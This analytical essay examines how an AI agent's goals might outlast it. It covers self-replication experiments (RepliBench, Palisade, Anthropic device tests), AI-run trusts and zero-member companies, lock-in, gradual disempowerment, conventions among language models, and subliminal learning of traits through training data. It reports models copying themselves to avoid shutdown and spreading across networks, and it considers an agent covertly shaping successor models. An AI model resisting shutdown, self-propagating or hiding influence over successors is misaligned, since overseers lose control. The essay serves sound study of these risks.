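Researchers at Fudan University in China tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Meta model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the Alibaba model did so in 90%. In one scenario, the models copied themselves to avoid being shut down. In another, they made copies that would also copy themselves. BGR stresses that the models were following orders in both scenarios.

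The usual baseline from 2025 is *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, which divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of their original location, setting up the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. It has 20 groups of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

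A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models often failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the work, also warns that a model that succeeds at every separate task might still fail at the whole sequence. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps would complete all five only about a third of the time.

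Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them suitable tools and directed them at machines with deliberate weaknesses. Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* gives these results:

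| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents didn't install themselves because they had no access to their own weights. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers used Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, as a substitute. The 81% success rate therefore measures how often the agents started another company's model, which is not self-propagation in the narrow sense. It is still a large improvement over the roughly 5% that Claude Opus 4 managed a year earlier. A successful replica could also attack another machine and make another copy.

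Security experts doubted that the results would carry over to well-defended networks. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Antoine Casanova-Mazet described the system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without human help. Jeff Watkins also told Live Science that he was more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents spreading for their own reasons.

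Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more alarmed. According to Futurism, he thinks that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. O'Reilly's point about file size is a good answer for today's largest models, but weaker for models small enough to fit on ordinary devices.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with smaller models and cheap household devices. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

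The devices were slow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers ran a somewhat larger model across 15 television boxes, each costing about $55, and together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a page of 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes.

A separate experiment tested whether an agent could spread through a network of eight simulated devices that the researchers had left open to it. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a ninetieth as many parameters. Tom's Hardware points out that models good enough to complete the sequence were too large for the cheap devices, while those that fitted could not complete it reliably.

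Zhou and Freeman think this gap may close soon. They estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a system to spread slowly, taking days to double, but to be hard to shut down because it has no central point. Igor Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems.

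Even an agent that spread successfully might gain few resources. Criminals already control large networks of hijacked household devices. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article, reports Anthropic's estimate that a network about the size of one of these could hold 133,000 copies of a small model. Their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, chips that companies use to run AI. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would take about 51 days to become 133,000.

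An agent with money could rent 40 such chips instead. The advantage of the 133,000 copies would be that no single owner could switch them all off. But an update that fixed a weakness they all relied on could stop many of them at once.

Copies might also change as they spread. In Anthropic's tests, instances of the small model could leave notes for later ones about setting up new hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that by the fifth generation the success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. Good notes helped, but a mistaken note could spread in the same way, so later copies may behave differently from the first even if the weights are copied exactly.

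### Copying without being told

Some researchers have tested whether agents copy themselves without being asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent does ordinary work on a group of servers, under instructions that don't mention replication. The researchers check whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources leads it to start copies of itself.

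*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) takes a similar approach with more than 20 agents. It concludes that significant risks of self-replication are common under realistic pressures. It also cautions that a high replication success rate does not necessarily mean a high risk, because an agent may be able to copy itself without tending to do so at the wrong time.

These tests are more relevant to an agent's choices than tests in which someone orders it to copy itself. But a good system administrator would often start more instances of a busy service. If an agent starts two more instances to serve a queue of users, stays within its budget and stops them when the queue is empty, it has made sensible use of copying. It would be more worrying if the agent exceeded a limit it knew about, hid the extra instances or kept them running when they no longer helped with its task.

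An agent might also copy itself to survive being shut down. Futurism mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after being told it was about to be shut down. This is closer to Omohundro's self-preservation, but the motive is hard to identify. The system might have been protecting a goal or imitating one of the many stories in which a computer tries to escape.

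None of these cases comes close to Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines and copies itself although its only goal is to win at chess. In May 2026, O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet made a language model spread this way outside a test. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated a system that could spread by itself between household devices in ordinary use.

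A better test of Omohundro's claim would give an agent a long task, a budget and several ways to protect its work, without recommending any of them. The agent could pay for a running copy, keep a backup file or hire a technician to check on it every month. Researchers could then vary the prices and the chance that one event would disable every copy. An agent that copies itself only to protect its work should buy fewer copies as they become more expensive, and should switch to the technician when copies are likely to fail together. If it keeps buying copies anyway, it may have some other reason for doing so.

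## How organisations and law carry a purpose past its founder

The archive agent could hire a technician to check its disks every month, but somebody has to keep paying the technician after the agent is gone. People who want something done after they die have the same problem. Many have solved it by founding an organisation with its own money and written instructions for spending it.

### What a trust has to keep

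Suppose the library sets up a trust for the agent, since the agent can't own anything. A lawyer writes down the trust's purpose, which is to keep the collection readable for 200 years. The library transfers the agent's savings to three trustees, who become the legal owners but may spend the money only on the collection. If a trustee goes bankrupt, their creditors can't touch the fund. The deed explains how to choose a new trustee when one dies or retires, and a court can appoint one if that method fails.

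Someone also has to be able to object if the trustees spend the money on themselves. In a private trust, the beneficiaries can sue. A charity often has no definite beneficiaries, so in the United States a state's attorney general can usually sue the trustees. In a company, the owners can vote the managers out, but they can also vote to use the money for something else.

The purpose, the money and the means of enforcement all have to last, but nobody involved has to resemble the founder, whereas a lineage of wolves continues only if wolves produce more wolves. In year 150, the trustees might be an accountant, a retired judge and someone with no interest in old records. They will probably still have the disks recopied, because that is their job and a court could remove them if they neglected it.

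### Franklin's 200-year loans

Benjamin Franklin tried something very like this in 1789, when he added a supplement to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints his instructions. Each city had to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Franklin wanted to help such tradesmen because two friends had once lent him the money to set up as a printer. Two respectable citizens had to guarantee each loan. The borrower repaid a tenth of it every year, and the managers lent the repayments to other borrowers.

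Franklin expected each city to have £131,000 after 100 years. It would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He admitted that he had "perhaps too much flattered" himself "with a vain Fancy" in supposing that the plan would continue without interruption.

| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's gift | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| His forecast after 100 years | £131,000 | £131,000 |
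| His forecast after 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18–20 million) | £4,061,000 (about $18–20 million) |
| What the fund held in early 1993 | Almost $5 million | About $2.26 million |

The final sums come from a newspaper column by DeLeon (1993). *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives a combined value of $6.5 million for 1991, compared with a forecast of $36 million.

Franklin's forecast assumed that the funds would earn 5% every year, with no bad debts, costs or idle money. Vierling calculated that Boston's fund grew by about 4.46% a year in its first century. That small difference in growth left the city with about $383,000 instead of the forecast $638,000 or so. Boston then kept about $102,000 in the fund, which grew by roughly 4% a year until 1993.

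The kind of borrowers Franklin had in mind also disappeared. Large factories replaced small workshops, and Vierling writes that by the 1920s there were practically no apprentices of the kind he meant to help. Boston put its money into an insurance company that Yenawine, in DeLeon's column, calls "a savings company for the rich". Philadelphia lent to hundreds of individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last 50 years. Yenawine thinks Philadelphia came closer to what Franklin wanted, though it ended up with less than half as much money as Boston. In his dissertation, he criticises both cities for failing to lend continuously.

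The managers of Franklin's Boston fund changed several times. Franklin had chosen the town's elected officers and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches, but Boston had no Presbyterian church when he died. When the town became a city in 1822, its aldermen took over from the old officers. They helped to run the fund for 82 years, until a court ruled in 1904 that they had no legal right to do so and appointed nine residents to serve with three ministers. The fund survived these changes, and none of the new managers needed to know anything about printing.

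Other people kept finding new uses for the money. Boston used its first payout to build a school for working tradespeople. Mental Floss' *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia* reports that the city's fund later lent to more than 7,000 medical students. A 1958 law, at issue in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), would have paid the fund to a technical institute decades early, but Boston still had it in 1991. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the same court ruled that the trust had expired in 1991 and that the city and the state should share the money, as Franklin had wished.

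Philadelphia's mayor proposed spending his city's share on a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge decided instead that most of it should help recent graduates of the city's high schools enter trades, crafts and applied sciences.

Franklin's forecast was poor, but two centuries after his death his bequest was still affecting who got help with their training. It is a poor guide to what an ordinary will can do, because Franklin was famous enough for strangers to take an interest in his wishes. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie gave Boston about $408,000 to match its fund. Historians also rarely study bequests that vanished after 20 years, so the well-known cases may make bequests seem more durable than they usually are.

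### The dead hand

The medieval Church accumulated land for much longer than Franklin's trustees accumulated money. In 1139, a Church council declared priests' marriages invalid, partly out of concern that priests were passing church property to their sons. A bishop controlled his diocese's land while he held office, but he couldn't leave it to a child, and when he died, control passed to the next bishop.

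Donors kept giving the Church land, and it seldom gave any up. If the monasteries in one county received a thousandth of the land they didn't yet own each year and never sold any, they would own about 18% of the county after 200 years, even if they weren't especially good at farming.

This separated accumulation from family reproduction, but not from every kind of copying. The monasteries still relied on other people to have children who could become monks. Some also founded more monasteries. The Cistercian order began with one abbey in 1098 and had about 500 a century later, because each abbey could send out a group of monks to start another under the same rule.

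Granting land to an abbey caused trouble for lords because an abbey never died. When an ordinary tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir. If the heir was a child, the lord could take the profits until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he got the land back. Lawyers called this kind of permanent ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

Edward I of England responded with a law in 1279 that prohibited people from transferring land to religious bodies. If they did, the lord could take the land. Kings sold exemptions, so the law worked partly as a tax. Donors also got round it by giving land to friends, who held it for a monastery's benefit. Parliament extended the ban to these gifts in 1391, but the modern trust developed from similar arrangements.

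The mortmain laws made it harder for monasteries to gain land but let them keep what they already had. Henry VIII took that land between 1536 and 1540, when he closed about 800 monasteries. If an artificial agent held property for centuries, governments might likewise make it harder for the agent to gain more, or take what it already had.

### How a purpose gets lost

Governments have also limited how long people can control their property after they die. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, it must become certain who will own the property no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. Charities can last indefinitely, so a trust for a public archive could be legal where a trust for the founder's remote descendants was not. Some American states have since abolished the rule or allowed private trusts to last for centuries.

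The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, stayed within the rule. In his will, he told trustees to reinvest the income from his fortune until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. Parliament was alarmed at how large the fortune might become and passed a law in 1800 to restrict such schemes, though it didn't undo his. The family divided the money in 1859. By then, legal costs and poor management had consumed so much of the income that the fortune had hardly grown.

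Managers can have this effect without stealing, by taking fees that might each look reasonable. If a fund could earn 5% a year but its managers take an extra 1% of it in fees each year, after 200 years it will have only about a seventh of the money it would have had without those fees.

A court can also redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose, under a doctrine called cy pres, if the original purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal. Beryl Buck left the bulk of her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. The oil shares in her estate then turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but the court refused.

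*The Buck Trust* (2020) points out that the will requires the money to be spent in Marin County but doesn't say that only its residents may benefit, so money spent there could also help people elsewhere. The archive's deed would raise similar problems. A court might have to decide whether a file is still "readable" if only one museum has a machine that opens it.

A company is a less reliable way to carry a purpose for 200 years. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. About half died within ten years. Companies were less likely to die just after they joined the market, but after that their chance of dying in a given year was about the same at any age.

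Daepp and colleagues made four estimates of this half-life. Three were between 10 and 12 years. The fourth, 7 years, was biased towards short lives because it left out companies that were still alive when the data ended.

"Death" is a slightly misleading word here, because mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, and the factories and staff of an acquired company often carry on. Bankruptcy caused 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. A company that bought the archive might keep every disk, but unless the archive had a separate legal claim, the new owner could decide that nobody needed to read them.

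Daepp and colleagues estimate that a company with a constant death rate of 10% a year has about a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of lasting 100 years and about a one in a billion chance of lasting 200. These extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A half-life of exactly ten years would raise the chances to about one in 1,000 and one in a million. The data also cover only 60 years, and the researchers acknowledge that some companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, supposedly the oldest company in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

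The figures are also for publicly traded companies. They are a good reason not to put the archive in one, but they are weak evidence about charitable trusts, which have no shares for a rival to buy.

### Digital instructions and staff who never retire

Lock-in occurs when a set of goals or rules persists for a very long time and is hard to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could make lock-in much easier. An institution could store a detailed account of its values digitally, keep copies in many places and correct any errors. AI staff could then carry out those values without ageing, retiring or gradually adopting new ones. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or more, unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action interrupted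 it.

The argument is strongest for storage. Suppose the archive's instructions fill four pages, or about 100,000 bits (the ones and zeros in a computer file), and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any month. A single copy would collect about 240 errors in 200 years. With three copies, a program could compare them every month and correct any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. An error would get through only if the same bit flipped in two copies in the same month. For any given bit, the chance of that is about three in a trillion each month, so the chance of even one wrong bit after 200 years is less than one in 1,000.

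But Franklin's instructions survived, and Vierling could print them in 1923, including the requirement that borrowers be married. The problem was that the kind of borrower Franklin described no longer existed, and even a perfect copy of the text gave the trustees no guidance on what to do about it.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could store an entire AI system that understood the founder's wishes and restart it whenever a difficult case arose. Such an adviser would have helped the Philadelphia judge. The adviser would still need to learn what had changed since its last consultation, and its conclusions might depend on who told it. Resetting it after each case would keep its views from drifting but also prevent it from learning from its mistakes.

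The plan is simplest if an AI system's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, like a program's settings file. The institution could then protect the goals and improve everything else. If the goals are spread through the same weights as the system's knowledge, retraining it to handle new file formats might also change them. The institution would then have to keep the old system or test each new one thoroughly. It would also have to get the goals right at the start, because accurate copying would preserve any mistakes in them.

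An institution's purpose also faces separate dangers from inside and outside. Suppose the archive's trustees change every 20 years, with a 5% chance each time that the new ones will abandon the purpose. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.5% chance that a government seizes the fund. Over 200 years, the purpose has about a 22% chance of surviving both risks. If AI trustees cut the risk at each change to 0.1%, that chance rises only to about 36%, because the risk of seizure stays the same.

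That is why Finnveden and his co-authors' claim about millions of years depends on an institution powerful enough to defend itself. They imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create one. An archive subject to a country's courts and tax inspectors is much weaker, and "deliberate action" is what ended the monasteries. Their argument makes it plausible that AI could remove some of the oldest causes of institutional decay, but it gives little reason to expect an ordinary trust to outlast the government it operates under.

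An institution of this kind might also have to copy agents. If the archive agent staffs the trust with 50 running instances that have its design and goal, it has propagated itself in the narrow sense. But the purpose may be just as safe without such propagation, for example if the trust has one AI manager and replaces it with a different model every ten years.

### A company with nobody in it

AI staff can follow a trust deed while people remain the legal owners. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) argues in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that software could do without human owners. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American type of business. Its owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement.

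Bayern's method has a few simple steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves the company.

A company run by a program can still own property and sign contracts, because the company is a legal person. The program is not, but its decisions count as the company's. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explains that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. For example, a contract could say that the company will buy ten disks whenever the program prints "10", so the program can order disks without having any rights of its own. He thinks current law allows this.

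Some American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so the method needs a state that lets the operating agreement override that rule. One such state might be enough, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal arrangements even when it does business elsewhere (Bayern, 2019).

Critics reply that courts would find a way to stop this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists several versions of the objection: the result is too far outside legal experience, judges would be afraid of robots taking over, or the law exists to promote human rights. His best answer is that requiring a human member would achieve very little, because the law already permits companies that nobody can effectively control. A company could have one member who had signed a contract promising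 never to change the agreement, or thousands of members who may act only if they all agree, which in practice they never would.

This argument is strong on what the statutes allow but less convincing as a forecast of what would happen to a rich company of this kind, because a legislature that dislikes the result can change the statute. The company would also have to meet other parties' rules. For example, a bank usually has to identify somebody who controls a company before opening an account for it.

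The law in 2026 leaves much of this unsettled. AI systems are not legal persons anywhere in the United States, and Idaho and Utah have laws against treating them as such. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Scholars of AI and law writing for Technical.ly note that several states don't require people to oversee an LLC's operations, and that in some states a company can be left with no human owner, for example after all its partners have died. They suggest teaching AI systems to obey the law. No court seems to have ruled on a company whose members were all deliberately removed so that software could run it.

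A more basic weakness for the archive is that the arrangement preserves the purpose and the money but removes the people who would normally enforce the purpose. A supplier could sue over an unpaid bill. But if the program gradually stopped recopying disks and began trading currencies, there would be no members to object, and an attorney general who supervises charities might have no authority over an ordinary business. A charitable trust that hired the archive agent as an adviser would give the agent less freedom but would probably protect the disks better.

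### When institutions need people less

A purpose can also change while the institution does well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems can't work without them. People influence these systems openly, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because employers need workers, shops need customers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

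If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose market share to firms that didn't. Wages would fall as a share of income, so people would have less to spend and less influence over what firms produced. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to care what workers thought. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government, which would make it harder for voters to reverse these changes.

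Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI system that plans to take power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an unlikely but severe case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

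Usefulness may not matter this much. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, and courts enforce trusts for children and even for animals. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that these protections exist in societies that still depend on human workers. Past societies can't settle the matter because, as they emphasise, all of them depended on people. The change in incentives they describe is plausible, but their argument provides no good way to estimate how quickly laws and habits would yield to it.

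The scenarios also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while firms and governments still needed millions of people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

The same thing could happen to the archive trust on a small scale. Suppose that in year 80 most of its income comes from AI companies that want the records as training data, while human readers pay nothing and need a heated room. The trustees shorten the opening hours, then close the room, and later keep the files only in a format that machines can use. They can truthfully report that every record is still readable. An attorney general could sue the trustees on behalf of human readers, but only if someone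 in that office still thought the case was worth bringing.

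## How norms, training data and successor systems carry influence

Someone in the attorney general's office would have to think the reading-room case is worth bringing, and that depends on what people expect of an archive at the time. The archive agent could try to shape those expectations without a trust or a company. Other people and systems might adopt its way of working, later AI models might learn from what it wrote, or it might help build the system that replaces it.

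### Four inches in the dark

In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People can't measure how far, so they rely on what others report. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to see how long an invented tradition would last. MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the version with the most planted participants, who secretly worked for the experimenters. Four people gave their estimates aloud. The three planted members said the light had moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas people in groups without planted members said about 4. After each round, or "generation", a newcomer replaced one planted member, so none remained by the fourth.

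Baum, Richerson and colleagues note in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* that the exaggeration lasted for several more replacements after the people who introduced it had left. But it shrank quickly in every version of the experiment, and starting with more planted members made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell thought it shrank because each newcomer guessed slightly lower than the people they had learned from, and the next newcomer then learned from those lower guesses.

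MacNeil and Sherif suspected that a norm of exactly 15 or 16 inches was too strange to last. They repeated the experiment with planted members whose estimates ranged more widely, from 9 to 15 inches in some groups and from 15 to 21 in others.

| Generation without planted members | Mean estimate after a 9–15 inch norm | Estimates still in that range | Mean estimate after a 15–21 inch norm | Estimates still in that range |
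|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 inches | 91% | 15.9 inches | 63% |
| Second | 10.6 inches | 83% | 13.1 inches | 28% |
| Fourth | 9.9 inches | 72% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.3 inches | 27% | 6.5 inches | 2% |

Groups that had never had planted members averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth generation. The milder exaggeration's excess over that average shrank by about 12% per generation, and the wilder one's by over 20%. These rates are rough because there were only two groups of each kind. Suppose the archive agent's custom of recopying the oldest tenth of the collection faded by 12% with each change of staff, and archivists left to themselves would recopy nothing. After ten changes of staff, they would be recopying less than 3% of the collection.

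An arbitrary custom may not fade if no alternative is easier. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three had to choose, without talking, numbers that added to a target. The experimenters taught each group one procedure, although at least 25 would have worked. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, even though other procedures were just as easy.

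A custom can also last because it benefits the people who follow it. Baum and colleagues had groups of four students solve word puzzles and replaced one student every 12 minutes. A red puzzle paid each student 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but made the group wait before starting another. When the wait was three minutes, red earned more per hour, and all six groups strongly preferred it by the fourth generation. Experienced members explained the choice to newcomers, sometimes with a false theory of how the game worked. When the wait was one minute, blue earned about 25% more than red, but most groups kept changing their minds, apparently because such a modest advantage was too hard to notice.

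The archive agent would therefore benefit from starting a custom that is easy to follow and visibly useful. The agent would still depend on newcomers to adopt the custom, and any of them could change it slightly.

### Norms with penalties

The people in the dark room faced no penalty for saying "four inches", but real norms often come with penalties for breaking them, which can make them last much longer.

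Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can sustain a custom whether or not it does any good. Suppose an archive has 21 archivists, and its custom of recopying costs each of them £10 worth of time. Each colleague who enforces the custom can impose a £1 penalty on anyone who skips it. If all 20 colleagues enforce it, skipping costs £20, so recopying is cheaper. A rule that everyone must wear a £10 green hat would be just as stable under the same penalties, which explains the "anything else" in the title.

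The enforcers also need a reason to act. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers lose something by punishing, so people who follow a rule but leave the punishing to others do better. Boyd and Richerson propose that enforcers also penalise people who fail to punish. If imposing a penalty costs an archivist 50p, and failing to impose it costs £1 for each colleague who objects, enforcing is also the cheaper choice. People may punish without this incentive. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish those who don't cooperate even when they interact only once.

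Penalties help to keep a norm going, but they don't explain how it becomes common. If only eight of the 20 colleagues enforce recopying, skipping it costs £8 and saves £10, so the custom collapses. The archive agent would have to persuade more than ten colleagues to enforce recopying before it could safely leave the custom to the archivists. Enforcement also preserves a rule that has changed. If colleagues check only whether someone has signed the recopying register, people may keep signing it long after they have stopped recopying.

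### Conventions among language models

In later decades, many of the archive's workers might be AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models can form and keep conventions. They usually ran 24 agents at a time, all based on the same model, and paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

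With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once a group agreed, it normally kept using the same letter indefinitely.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 56.3% by their third. After two failed matches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Groups of these agents tended to settle on M, which nobody could have predicted from a single agent's first choice.

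Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. The 2% result came from agents that remembered only three interactions instead of five, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

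A short memory would help a new convention outlast the agents that introduced it. Once every agent has seen only the new letter in its last five interactions, none has the old letter in memory. But adopting a letter is much less demanding than maintaining a custom of recopying disks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers instructed the committed agents to be stubborn. The experiment shows that a few agents can change what a group does, but not that agents would try to do so without instructions.

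Critics argued that the models might have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. Ashery and her co-authors dispute this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). How the other agents learned to coordinate makes little difference for the archive agent, as long as they adopt its custom.

A more important question is whether the agents have a norm or are just matching one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes what agents expect others to do from what they believe others expect of them. An agent that chooses M only to score points would presumably switch as soon as Q scored higher. An archivist who thinks colleagues would be right to complain if the recopying stopped might continue even if that meant giving something up.

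### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

An agent can also influence systems it never meets if its output becomes training data. The obvious way is to write openly about why archives matter and hope that later models learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger way, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

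1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, although it has trained only on numbers.

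A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its tendency to write the number 7 is u + v, and its tendency to favor owls is u. The teacher is the same model with u raised to 1, which increases both tendencies. A student that starts from the original weights has to raise u + v to 1 to match the teacher's 7s. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, because each has the same effect on 7s, so u reaches one half and the student favors owls half as strongly as the teacher. In an unrelated model, the weights that control 7s might not affect the tendency to favor owls, and training on the same lists would then not pass it on.

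Cloud and colleagues gave a more general mathematical argument for models that start with the same weights, and in their experiments the effect did not pass between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it sometimes does pass between them. They used small research models, mostly from the Pythia family, and counted a run as successful if the student was more likely than every comparison student to name the target animal.

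| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Being related therefore helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. In Pythia models, much of the preference still passed on when the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo models, the same change removed most of the effect.

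Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues also saw a large difference between the two methods. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But the effect is evidently not unique to LoRA, because Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can pass on the preference if there is far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed this kind of transfer in a small model.

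Nief and colleagues' other finding is a bigger problem for an agent seeking lasting influence. They trained one student to like wolves while its instructions said it was ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of answers with the same instructions, but in about 1% when the instructions said it was Qwen, another company's model. A preference may therefore disappear when someone changes the opening sentence. A simple test may also miss a preference that is still there. Feng and colleagues report that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned their teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers.

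Some preferences pass on poorly, and others can broaden when they do pass on. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a trait passes on poorly if adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity can't produce it. Love of raccoons and love of giraffes were two such traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference could also strengthen similar preferences in the student. An agent that tried to pass on a love of old records might give its students a general liking for antiques.

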